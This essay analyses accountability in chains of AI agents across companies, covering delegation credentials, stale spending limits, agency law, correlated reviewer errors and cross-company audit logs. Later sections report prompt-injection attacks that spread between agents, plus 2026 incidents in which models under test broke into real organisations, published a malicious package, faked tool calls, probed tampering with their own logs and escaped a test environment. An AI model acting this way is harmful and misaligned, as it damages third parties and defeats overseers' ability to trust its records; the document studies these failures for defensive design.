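In Ruan's account of the cascade, each company resolves breaches within its own perimeter, and the client inspects only the service. Yet his collateral scheme assumes that the body at the top of the chain can detect a breach by "Company D", several links down, and trigger penalties that pass from link to link. He doesn't explain how that body would detect a breach inside a company whose systems it can't enter and whose name it may not know.

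The review after each job is a partial answer, because Ruan lets both sides' agents examine performance data and audit trails together. This access goes well beyond checking the rates, and he doesn't reconcile it with the promise to keep the provider's infrastructure hidden. The review also covers only the fintech, not its suppliers.

| Breach below the bank | Do the delivered rates reveal it? | What other evidence would help |
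|---|---|---|
| Missing decimals or late delivery | Yes, immediately | None needed |
| A rate far from the market | Yes, if the bank has a second source | A rate from a competing provider |
| An old rate on a calm day | Rarely | A signed and dated quote from the original source |
| Work passed to a supplier the bank would have refused | No | A signed record from every link |
| The bank's requests sold, or used to train a model | No | An audit of the systems that handled them |
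| Unapproved software used for the conversion | Only if it changes the result | An attestation of the software that ran |

Checking more deliveries helps the bank catch some of these breaches but not others. Let *p* be the share of deliveries that the bank checks and *q* the chance that a check on a faulty delivery exposes the fault. The probability of catching at least one of *k* faulty deliveries is then 1 − (1 − *pq*)^*k*. If the bank checks 5% of deliveries and a check always exposes the fault, it has a 64% chance of catching at least one of 20 faulty deliveries. If a check exposes the fault only half the time, the chance falls to 40%. If the fault leaves no mark on the delivered rate, *q* is zero, and the bank won't find the fault even if it checks every delivery.

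A second source may not be independent of the first, because two competing fintechs may buy from the same data supplier. Their rates then agree even when both are wrong. Each fintech hides its suppliers, so the bank may mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

The bank can do better by requiring evidence as well as output. It could require every rate to come with a zero-knowledge proof that the fintech calculated it from a signed quote less than an hour old. The fintech's model would stay private, and a stale quote would fail the check. The proof can't show that the quote was accurate when its source signed it. It also can't show what else the fintech did with the bank's requests. For that, the bank needs a contractual right to audit, which reduces the secrecy that makes the cascade attractive to providers.

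### Credentials that identify each party

A system that receives a request from another company's agent needs to verify which agent sent it, on whose behalf and within what limits. Most work on this builds on OAuth, the standard used when people allow an app to read their calendar. OAuth issues the app a token, a digital credential that it presents instead of the user's password.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) distinguishes two ways for one party to act for another. In impersonation, the agent presents a credential that makes it indistinguishable from its principal. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the credential identifies both. Impersonation is simpler, but the logs then attribute the agent's actions to the principal, which makes them a poor basis for any later inquiry.

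*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked tokens for agents. One identifies the user, and another identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether the user has revoked it. A seller who trusts the issuer can verify all three without having dealt with the agent before.

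The basic design covers a user, an agent and a service, but a supply chain needs a credential that survives several handovers. Token exchange provides part of this. A company presents its token to an authorisation server, which checks it and issues a new one for the next service. The new token can list the current actor and, nested inside that entry, the earlier ones. If the bank delegates to the fintech and the fintech to the data supplier, the final token can show all three.

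However, token exchange doesn't make a receiving system check the whole path. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for preserving or validating a chain over successive exchanges. An earlier draft states that previous actors "remain informational only". A server that follows the standard would therefore base its decision on the bank and the data supplier and disregard the fintech between them.

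Their draft defines six formats that disclose different amounts of the chain. The choice matters commercially because a fintech that discloses its supplier makes it easier for the bank to deal with the supplier directly. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the related problem that different kinds of token have no consistent way to represent an agent acting for somebody in another organisation. Both are individual proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and neither is a standard yet.

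The US standards institute, NIST, also has a project on the identity of software and AI agents. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that NIST's project treats the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as an obstacle to adoption by companies. According to the survey, without a standard format companies resort to replaying the user's token or to permanent access keys with broad powers.

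Two protocols now carry much of the traffic between agents and other systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents exchange tasks. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, described the gaps in each as of October 2025. MCP covered an agent's permission to use a tool server, but that server often needed custom code to prove its authority to the next service. A2A outlined how agents identify themselves to each other but didn't settle how one agent limits what the agents below it may do. Because both protocols, as Ruan writes, assume some other mechanism has already granted the authority, a company that adopts them still has to decide who may buy what.

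### Narrowing permissions at each step

The main safety rule for a chain is that nobody can pass on more authority than they have. If *P*₀ is the set of permissions the bank gives the fintech, *P*₁ the set the fintech gives its supplier, and *P*₂ the set the supplier passes on, then *P*₂ ⊆ *P*₁ ⊆ *P*₀. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a widely used login standard, makes this rule compulsory and requires recipients to validate the entire chain. It also recommends time limits and lets companies cap the length of a chain.

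South's OpenID paper compares two ways to enforce the narrowing of authority as it passes down the chain. With token exchange, an agent requests each narrower token from a central server, which slows the work but keeps control in one place. Newer token formats called Macaroons and Biscuits let the holder add restrictions without contacting anybody. They suit fast-moving networks of agents, but if the bank withdraws its permission, it has no sure way to cancel the copies further down the chain.

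The rule works well for permission to read a file but less well for a budget. Suppose a procurement firm may spend $10,000 on a client's behalf and gives two brokers a limit of $10,000 each. Both delegations satisfy the rule, since neither broker can spend more than the firm could, but together the brokers can spend $20,000. If each broker then gives two more agents the same limit, those four agents can spend $40,000. Somebody has to keep a running total, and each agent has to check it before spending, so a credential checked offline can't enforce a shared budget.

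Narrowing also assumes that both sides describe permissions in the same terms. When agents belong to different organisations, South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent translate its instructions into its own system's permissions and send those back for approval. In their example, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies that it will use read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and the user or the first agent approves and logs this. South and colleagues acknowledge that the limits must still be enforced in the other organisation's system, so the approach depends critically on that system's reliability.

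### Valid permission, wrong purpose

An agent can stay within its permissions and still use them for the wrong party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler with permission to write to a system directory. A user who had no right to touch the billing file in that directory told the compiler to save debugging output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

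Agents that read other companies' data are exposed to the same problem. Suppose the fintech's agent holds a credential to read the bank's balances so that it can convert them. An attacker inserts an instruction into the data supplier's file to attach those balances to the next request, and the agent follows it. The credential is genuine, current and within its limits, and every check on the delegation chain succeeds. *AI Identity* reports that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a software-security foundation, lists the exploitation of delegation chains among the main risks of agentic applications.

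Narrow permissions limit the damage. If the fintech needs only the day's total in each currency, the bank shouldn't let it read individual accounts. Reid and colleagues also advise companies to treat any link or address that a counterparty supplies as content to read, never as a command.

Hardy's remedy was to make each request carry the requester's own permission. The supplier has no right to the bank's balances, so a request carrying only the supplier's permission would fail. This remedy is hard to apply to a language model, which reads instructions and data as one stream of text and may be unable to tell whose request it is carrying out. Ordinary software outside the model therefore has to track where each request came from.

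### A spending limit that changes too late

In Reid and colleagues' procurement example, one company's agent checked its $20,000 limit on the first day and closed a deal after the manager had cut the limit to $10,000. They call this an unsanctioned transaction, a deal the principal didn't authorise. This is easy to fix when the buyer runs the agent, because the agent only has to check the limit again before it commits.

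Suppose the company hires a procurement firm, which hires a hardware broker, and the broker's agent negotiates with the seller. On Monday the company gives the firm a credential with a $20,000 limit, and the firm exchanges it for a narrower credential for the broker, with an $18,000 limit. Both expire on Friday. On Tuesday the seller verifies the broker's credential. On Wednesday the manager lowers the limit to $10,000, and on Thursday the broker's agent buys the servers for $17,000.

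| Place where a limit is stored | Limit on Thursday | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The company's access system | $10,000 | The manager changed it there |
| The firm's credential | $20,000 | It is a copy from Monday |
| The broker's credential | $18,000 | It has no live link to the firm's credential |
| The seller's record | $18,000 | The seller has had no reason to check again |

The outdated permission remains in three places, all outside the company. Even if the company had revoked the firm's credential on Wednesday, the broker's could have remained valid, because under Jones's standard each exchange is a one-time event that doesn't tightly link the old token to the new one. An implementation can pass revocations on, but the standard doesn't require it.

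The narrowing rule didn't help either. The broker's $18,000 limit was below the firm's $20,000 on Monday, when the firm delegated, but above the company's $10,000 on Thursday. The purchase should be subject to the lowest *current* limit in the chain, min($10,000, $20,000, $18,000) = $10,000, and only a check that reaches the company can find it.

Shorter expiry times reduce the problem. Suppose each credential lasts an hour, and the company cuts the limit just after issuing one to the firm. In the last minute of that hour, the firm can exchange its credential for a new one for the broker, so the old limit can remain in force for almost two hours. In a chain of *n* such credentials, it can remain in force for almost *n* hours. If no credential may outlast the one it came from, the maximum is one hour, however long the chain is.

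South's OpenID paper describes a protocol for broadcasting security events, including revocations, in near real time. It works if every company in the chain subscribes and acts on the messages. The paper also suggests limiting the number of operations a credential allows. That would stop an agent from making a hundred small purchases after a revocation, but it wouldn't have stopped this purchase, which needed only one operation.

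Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which the same paper covers, separates the buyer's general instruction from approval of a specific purchase, with a signed record for each. If the company had to sign the second record itself, the manager would have seen the $17,000 price on Thursday. But the protocol lets an agent generate the second record when the purchase meets the conditions of the original instruction, which here permitted $20,000.

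Reid and colleagues propose that both agents send a structured acknowledgement of the terms before they commit, followed by a clearance period in which either principal can intervene. When only two companies are involved, this lets the people who set the limit see the price. In the longer chain, the two agents belong to the broker and the seller, so the company may not see either acknowledgement. The company's contract with the firm, and the firm's contract with the broker, would have to require the broker to get the company's confirmation. The firm and the broker might resist this if they earn a margin on the price, because the company would learn what the seller charged.

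### When the purchase binds the company

If nobody stopped the purchase, whether the company has bought the servers depends first on what it delegated. A firm that buys servers on its own account and resells them has taken on a task but has no power to make contracts for its client, so the company owes only what it promised the firm. The fintech is this kind of supplier, since the bank asks it for rates and doesn't authorise it to sign anything. The law of agency matters when the firm and the broker buy in the company's name.

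The rules below follow the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law. Other common-law countries have broadly similar rules. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, so the legal agents here are the firm and the broker, not their software. South and colleagues cite a dispute in which Air Canada denied responsibility for information its chatbot had given a customer. A tribunal held the airline responsible because the chatbot was part of its website.

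**Actual authority** is what the principal has led its agent to believe the agent may do. The principal can withdraw it at any time, but the withdrawal takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. The manager changed a setting in the company's system and told nobody, so the firm and the broker probably still had actual authority to spend $17,000 on Thursday. If the manager had emailed the firm on Wednesday, the firm's authority would have dropped to $10,000 at once. The broker's authority would be less clear, because the broker had heard nothing.

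In the original example, the company's own software made the purchase, so there was no separate agent to notify. A court would judge whether the company had agreed to the deal by what its system communicated to the seller. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 American states have adopted, two programs can form a contract even if nobody reviewed its terms. The company has probably bought the servers here too.

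**Apparent authority** protects a third party who reasonably believes that an agent has authority, provided that the belief comes from something the principal, not just the agent, said or did. If the email did reach the firm, actual authority is in doubt, but the seller can still point to a valid credential that leads back to the company and permits $18,000. If the credential identified only the firm and the broker, the seller would have a weaker case against the company.

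South and colleagues argue that verifiable delegation reduces the need to rely on apparent authority, since a seller can check what the agent may do. This holds while the credential is up to date, but once it is stale, its signature makes the seller's mistaken belief in the agent's authority more reasonable and so strengthens the seller's claim. The company could reply that the credential gave an address for checking revocation and that the seller never used it. Courts have yet to settle how often a reasonable seller must check when dealing with an AI agent.

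**Ratification** makes an unauthorised deal binding afterwards. If the manager learns the price and has the servers installed anyway, the company has accepted the whole contract. It can't keep the servers and offer only $10,000 for them. The principal must know the important facts for ratification to apply, but it may not know them if other agents handle the delivery. A warehouse agent might book in the servers and a payment agent might pay the invoice before any person notices the price. The company could then argue that it never knowingly accepted, but this argument weakens the longer the invoice is available to read.

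A **sub-agent** is someone an agent appoints to do part of the principal's work. The firm needed the company's permission, express or implied, to appoint the broker. If it had that permission, the broker's purchase binds the company as if the firm had made it, and the firm is responsible to the company for the broker's conduct. If it didn't, the broker had no actual authority to buy at any price, and the seller would have to rely on apparent authority or ratification. A credential should therefore state both how much its holder may spend and whether the holder may delegate further.

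Rules for automated contracts supplement these doctrines. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, parties can agree on a procedure for detecting errors. If one party skips it, the other may be able to escape an error that the procedure would have caught. If the marketplace requires each buyer's agent to confirm its limit before committing, and the company's agent fails to do so, the rule gives the company no way out. It is also doubtful whether an accurate record of a deal that exceeded an internal limit contains an error at all.

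The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* addresses the question more directly. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted it in July 2024 to supplement existing laws on electronic transactions (UN Information Service, 2024). It is a template for legislation and has no force until a country enacts it.

Article 7 of the text that UNCITRAL adopted attributes an automated system's action according to whatever procedure the parties have agreed. Without one, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. In the original example, that person is the company. An unexpected outcome doesn't by itself defeat attribution, so the manager's surprise at the price makes no difference. Article 8 broadly stops the other party from relying on an action that it knew, or should have known, the first party didn't expect. A seller who had seen a valid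 limit of $20,000 had no reason to suspect that the company didn't expect the price.

Article 7 is harder to apply to the three-company purchase. The broker uses the agent that closed the deal, so the default rule probably attributes the purchase to the broker. Whether the purchase binds the company depends on the agency rules above, because Article 7 leaves the legal consequences of attribution to other law.

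The companies could avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing on a procedure. Their contracts might provide, for example, that no order above $5,000 counts as the company's unless the company's own system has confirmed it within the past hour. Such a clause would have stopped the $17,000 order from counting as the company's, but only if the seller had also agreed to it. The European Law Institute is preparing standard terms for automated contracts between businesses. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft that the institute hasn't yet approved.

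## How failures spread and how their origin is traced

A confirmation clause can only stop an order that somebody would have refused. If a data supplier sends a day-old exchange rate and nobody recognises the error, the fintech reformats the rate and the bank enters it in its ledger. Ruan argues that a cascaded supply chain keeps such failures from spreading because each company's own adjudicating body detects a breach and deals with it before it can reach the client upstream.

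The argument needs three premises. Each company must detect its own faults, it must stop faulty outputs before they leave the company, and where several companies check the same work, their checks must fail independently, so that one company catches what another misses. Ruan asserts the first two premises and relies on the third without defending it. Tomašev and colleagues state the third explicitly in their proposal for layered defences, which they expect to be robust if the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated.

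Separation contains some failures. If the fintech's agents crash or use up their computing budget, the bank's agents keep running, and the bank can turn to another provider. But the link between two companies exists to carry output, and a wrong answer in the expected format passes through as easily as a correct one.

### A fault that no single company can see

Partners can interpret a field such as "deadline" differently, a risk that Reid and colleagues call semantic divergence. The failure is silent because each agent continues with its own interpretation.

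Suppose the supplier's file has a "timestamp" field. The supplier uses it for the time it published the file, but the fintech takes it to mean the time the market quoted the rate. At 9:00 the supplier publishes yesterday's closing rate. At 9:20 the fintech's agent confirms that the timestamp is less than an hour old and accepts the rate.

The rate is wrong even though all three organisations' checks succeed. The supplier's adjudicators confirm that each file carries its time of publication. The fintech's adjudicators confirm that their agents reject any rate with a timestamp more than an hour old. The bank confirms that the rate has eight decimal places.

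No agent broke its own company's rules, so stricter adjudicators wouldn't help. The failure came from a difference between the two companies' rulebooks, and neither company's adjudicating body has a reason to read both. The interface specification the companies negotiated could define "timestamp", but only if somebody foresaw that the word was ambiguous. Reid and colleagues add that the security foundation OWASP treats such differences as an opening for attack, since a hostile agent could exploit a term that the two sides understand differently.

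### Malicious instructions that pass for data

Bad outputs are easier to stop before release when the inspector knows what they look like. A negative exchange rate is obvious, but an inspector may miss a paragraph of market commentary that contains an instruction to the next agent.

Reid and colleagues draw on Lee and Tiwari (2024), who described an attack they called prompt infection. The attacker hides instructions in data, as in the confused-deputy problem, but also instructs the agent to copy them into its own messages, so each infected agent exposes the agents it deals with. A compromised agent may also reword the instructions as it passes them on, so a filter that recognises the original version can miss the new one. Each organisation sees only a small oddity on its own side, such as an unexpected request to an outside service.

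Attackers already try to inject instructions into AI agents on public platforms. On Moltbook, a social platform for agents, researchers cited by Reid and colleagues counted 506 attempts within 72 hours, 60 of them duplicates from one actor. The count doesn't show how many agents obeyed. According to a separate disclosure, anyone could edit existing posts without logging in, so an attacker could make a post malicious after an organisation had inspected it.

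*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of agents in these conditions. Six agents ran for two weeks, each on its own virtual machine with lasting memory, an email account, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run commands. Twenty AI researchers used the agents normally and tried to break them. The paper documents eleven representative cases and five unsuccessful attempts to break the agents. In some of the cases, unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, and agents also circulated defamatory claims about a person. In one of the unsuccessful attempts, agents coordinated their response to a suspicious request, so communication between agents can also spread caution.

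Ruan cites one of these cases as evidence of cascading failure. Harmful rules in an editable shared file reached other agents, and about half of the agents downstream complied. The study had only six agents, so that is two or three at most. The researchers were looking for vulnerabilities, for which one example is enough, so their cases can't be used to estimate how often harmful rules would spread between agents in businesses. The agents also worked without anything like an adjudicating body, so we don't know how many cases such a body would have stopped.

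Ruan excludes reasoning agents from the execution stage, which is an advantage here because a program that only multiplies two numbers can't obey an instruction hidden in a comment. The linked contracts between two companies are also an obvious place for a filter. But reasoning agents still negotiate the specification and review the audit trails after the job, so a malicious instruction in a log would reach the client's agents during the review meant to find faults.

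Reid and colleagues suggest passing outside text to a quarantined agent that is permitted only to paraphrase it. They also recommend taint tracing, which tags each piece of data with its origin and carries the tag through every later stage. Tracing is simple when a program copies a number from one table to another. But if a language model reads ten tagged documents and writes one paragraph, the cautious course is to give the paragraph all ten tags, which leaves an investigator with ten possible sources to check.

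### Reviewers with the same blind spots

The supplier, the fintech and the bank might each review every rate and catch 80% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, an error gets past all three with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. If all three miss the same errors, 20% get through, and the second and third reviews catch no additional errors.

Most real cases probably lie in between. Let *s* be the share of errors that no reviewer can see. Suppose each reviewer catches 80% of all errors, and that reviewers catch the errors they can see independently of one another. The share that gets past *n* reviewers is then *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − 0.8/(1 − *s*))^*n*.

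| Share of errors that no reviewer can see | Errors that pass three reviewers | Errors that pass ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 0.00001% |
| 1% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |

If three reviewers share a blind spot of only 5%, together they miss nearly seven times as much as they would if they were independent, and adding seven more reviewers barely helps. The bank can't detect the problem by measuring each reviewer separately, because each catches 80% in every row of the table.

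Software engineers encountered this problem long before language models. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 versions written to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs were individually reliable, but they failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

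Language models may be worse in this respect, since many organisations use the same few. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the most accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their makers and designs differed. The study measured answers to benchmark questions and a résumé-screening task, so its results can't be used to set *s* for a chain of financial agents. They do make zero implausible, even if each company picks a different vendor.

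A company can choose to use a single model everywhere. Reid and colleagues point out that counterparties end up using the same model by accident because they buy from the same commercial providers, and that nobody can see the overlap unless an agreement requires disclosure. The bank could ask the fintech which model its reviewing agents use, but the bank's contract would have to require the fintech to ask the supplier the same question.

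In Shapira and colleagues' study, agents on the same Discord server also shared a model. All four agents on one server used Kimi K2.5, and both agents on the other used Claude Opus 4.6. When an unsafe practice passed between two agents on one server, the message may have been persuasive, or both agents may have had the same weakness. An experiment would have to mix models within each group to tell these explanations apart.

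### Finding the step that went wrong

Attributing a failure involves finding the action that caused it and the principal behind the agent that took that action. Researchers have concentrated on finding the action, mostly in systems that a single developer runs.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes 14 types of failure, derived from experts' reading of about 150 records of agents working together on tasks such as programming and mathematics. When several experts labelled the same records, their agreement reached 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers then used a language model to label more than 1,600 records from seven software frameworks.

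The 14 types fall into three groups. Flaws in the system's design, such as unclear roles, accounted for a little over two-fifths of the failures. About a third arose between agents, for example when one withheld information or ignored another's message. Most of the rest were verification failures, in which the system stopped too early or checked its result badly. This last group counts against the premise that each company catches its own faults, because the local check itself failed. But none of the systems crossed a company boundary, and they were open-source prototypes, which may be less reliable than products a bank would buy.

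*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could read the log of a failed task and identify which agent caused the failure and at which step. The researchers collected logs from 127 multi-agent systems, and human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time. The best result for the exact step was 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

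The researchers define the decisive step counterfactually. Let *Z*(*τ*) equal 1 if a run *τ* failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let *τ*′ be the run that results if agent *i*'s action at step *t* is replaced with a correct one and the run continues from there. The action was a decisive error if *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0. If there are several such errors, they blame the earliest.

Blaming the earliest decisive error makes a benchmark possible, but it is a doubtful way to assign blame between business partners. In the timestamp example, the rate would have been right if the supplier had stamped the file with the time of the quote, or if the fintech had read the field as the supplier meant it. Both companies' actions count as decisive, and the supplier takes the blame only because it acted first. If the fintech had also inverted the currency pair by mistake, correcting any one error would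 still have left the rate wrong, so no error would count as decisive and neither company would be blamed.

Later methods are more accurate. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) uses a language model to work out what would have happened if a suspect step had gone differently. It found the exact step in 47% of failures in automatically designed systems and 29% in a hand-designed system, compared with 17% and 12% for earlier methods. This accuracy could be enough to help an investigator decide where to look first. Automatic penalties would require much higher accuracy, because even on this benchmark the tools often identify the wrong step.

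The benchmark is also easier than a supply chain in one respect, because it provides a complete log in one place.

### Joining records across companies

When the bank discovers the wrong rate, the bank, the fintech and the supplier each have their own log. If nobody can join these logs, Reid and colleagues call the result a broken attribution chain. They propose a shared audit system in which each company keeps and signs its own segment of the log, and a common identity system connects the segments.

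Tracing a failure first requires every agent's identifier to lead to a principal whom any counterparty can verify. Otherwise an investigator may trace the whole sequence back to an agent nobody owns. Each company then records what its own agents do and attaches a digital signature to the record, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.

To make tampering evident, each entry can also contain a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and changing a single character changes the fingerprint. If the fintech alters Monday's entry on Friday, the fingerprint in Tuesday's entry no longer matches. The fintech could hide the change by rewriting every later entry as well, so it has to give its latest fingerprint to outsiders at regular intervals. Partners can also compare the fingerprints they hold to find out whether the fintech has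 shown them different versions of its log.

Segments join where companies hand work over. The supplier records the job number and the fingerprint of the file it sends, and the fintech records the same number and the fingerprint of the file it receives. Matching fingerprints show that both companies are referring to the same file, even if their clocks disagree. Fingerprints also let companies keep commercial data private, since the fintech can share them routinely and reveal the files only in a dispute.

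According to Reid and colleagues, a signature shows only that the company committed itself to the accuracy of the record, not that the recorded action happened.

| Question about a signed log entry | Does the signature answer it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Has anybody changed the entry since it was signed? | Yes | Nothing more |
| Whose key produced the signature? | Yes, if the identity system is sound | Nothing more |
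| Did the right agent use the key? | No, somebody may have stolen it | Keys that can't leave protected hardware |
| Did the recorded action take place? | No | The counterparty's record, or the state of the affected system |
| Is the log complete? | No | Numbered entries and the counterparty's record |
| Did the action cause the loss? | No | A test of what would have happened without it |

An honest company can still produce false records. In several of Shapira and colleagues' cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed they had not. A company that signs such a report puts a valid signature on a false statement. The agents in that study could also edit their own operating instructions, so a useful log has to preserve the instructions that applied when an agent acted.

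Omissions are harder to catch than alterations. A missing rate file is detectable because the supplier has a record of sending it. But if the fintech secretly sells the bank's requests to a third company, the fintech and the buyer can both leave the sale out of their logs, so the bank has no record of the sale to check.

Reid and colleagues expect a shared framework to supply the identity system and the log, but the bank and the data supplier have no such framework. The bank can get the supplier's records only if both contracts in the chain require access. Companies need to agree on this access before anything goes wrong, because afterwards each has a reason to withhold its log.

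### One testing firm and four developers

In 2026 several AI developers had to work out what their models had done in an environment that another company controlled. Irregular, an Israeli start-up that tests the security of AI systems, ran cybersecurity evaluations for Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that the models targeted invented companies in an environment that should have had no internet connection. A connection was open by mistake, and models broke into real organisations' systems.

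Google's model Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May during a test. One of them had the same name as an invented company in the test. Irregular ran the test environment, so it presumably had the fullest record, while the three companies had only the traces on their own systems. Irregular told Google about the intrusions at the end of July, about two months after they happened and after it had learned of a separate breach by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

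Google made sure the three companies knew about the breaches, and it notified the authorities, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. It made no public statement until the *Wall Street Journal* reported the breaches in September. Google's reason was that the model had done no damage. It attributed the breaches to a bug in the test environment, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*, and stressed that the model had stopped in all three cases.

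Irregular also ran the test in which Meta's model broke into a real third-party service, and it told Meta about the breach in late July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular attributes the breaches at all four developers to a single issue. Irregular also said it had fixed every known problem on its side.

Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that three Anthropic models breached three organisations during evaluations dating back to April. Anthropic attributed the breaches to misconfigured evaluations. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes how one of the models published a harmful software package in PyPI, a public library for the programming language Python.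 The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour before PyPI removed it. The owners of these systems, including a security company, had no contract with Anthropic or its tester.

OpenAI, which also had breaches in Irregular's tests, blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies. Its models had been told they were in a simulation, but the test systems had live internet access. If that account is right, this was semantic divergence between people, since each company had its own idea of what the other had agreed to provide.

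Constantin argues that the shared cause changes how the events should be interpreted. Four developers losing control of four models would be evidence about what the models can do, whereas one misconfigured environment is a problem of managing a supplier. Constantin seems right that the shared cause matters, and it bears on the premise that different models fail independently. The models came from four companies, but that variety gave no protection against a fault in the infrastructure they shared.

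The environment explains how the models could reach real companies, but not what they did once there. TechRadar contrasts Google's model, which stopped when it recognised that its targets were real, with those of other developers. Better evidence would require comparing the four sets of test records. The public accounts don't agree on dates. Constantin places the incidents in May and TechRadar places the other developers' in July, while Anthropic's go back to April.

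The four developers made their announcements separately over seven weeks, so one fault would have looked like several to outsiders until Irregular confirmed the connection. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, noted that Google had been one of the only AI labs that hadn't disclosed a lapse.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The Irish Times also connects Irregular with the breach at Hugging Face. But OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an internal evaluation in OpenAI's own environment, and Hugging Face traced the intrusion to an OpenAI test system. These accounts are more reliable on this point because OpenAI ran the agents and the test, and Hugging Face ran the systems the agents entered.

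Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the record. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. These actions showed what the intruder did and suggested that it was looking for the answers to the test. Only OpenAI's records could show how many agents had taken part and what they had written to one another.

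Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* recounts that the agents then targeted OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the activity on 19 July. Hugging Face had therefore acted six days before OpenAI, the company responsible for the agents, noticed them. OpenAI's report records earlier signs, as agents had used an internal software store to communicate in May and had caused an outage there in early July.

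This sequence is hard to reconcile with Ruan's assumption that a fault is detected where it arises before it reaches anyone else. OpenAI is among the companies best equipped to monitor agents, although it had switched off some safeguards for the test to measure what the models could do. It says its product guardrails would have flagged the activity as unsafe. One lesson in its report is that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of one another.

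Joining the records required unusual access. METR, which measures the capabilities of AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of them, spent six days on OpenAI's premises and accepted no payment. ITWeb reports that they found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face.

Their findings also show how far investigators can trust records that agents produce. About one agent in five looked into ways of tampering with its own records, and roughly 7% of the transcripts examined contained faked tool calls, where the text showed an action the agent had never performed. The agents didn't try to alter their written reasoning, apparently because they assumed that nobody recorded it. The reasoning was therefore a valuable source in this case, but it may become less valuable if agents learn that investigators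 read it. Some agents impersonated others, and the group responded by signing its messages. The signatures showed which agent had sent a message, but not whether the message was true.

The parties and observers gave different causes. OpenAI described the agents' actions as an unintended result of their attempts to solve the test. Hugging Face found two flaws in its own software. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, summarising a *Fortune* report, says that Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, and two co-authors pointed to the scoring, which gave an agent that couldn't answer the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. ITWeb adds that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

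These explanations are compatible. Stronger isolation, sounder software at Hugging Face or a penalty for cheating might each have prevented the breach, and the counterfactual test cannot rank them. Investigators can agree on every event in the log and still disagree about the cause because they disagree about who should have acted differently.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it tested its agents and secured its systems inadequately. The complaint also covers an incident on 20 September in which an agent left its test environment during training. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours until people intervened. No court has tested these allegations. If the account is accurate, detecting the problem quickly helped little because no automatic mechanism stopped the run.

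### Testing, monitoring and reporting together

A company can't find most of these faults by testing its own agents. In a joint test, the supplier, the fintech and the bank could place 1,000 known errors in practice data and record which errors each reviewer misses. Suppose each reviewer misses 200. If their mistakes were independent, about eight errors would get past all three. If 60 did, the test would have uncovered a shared blind spot that no company could have found alone. Reid and colleagues also recommend placing a deliberately compromised agent in the joint system to see how far its instructions spread.

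If a counterparty won't take part in a test, a company can build imitations of the counterparty's agents, perhaps from copies of its own agents. Reid and colleagues regard this as a weaker test. Copies also share the original's blind spots, so they are a poor way to find correlated errors.

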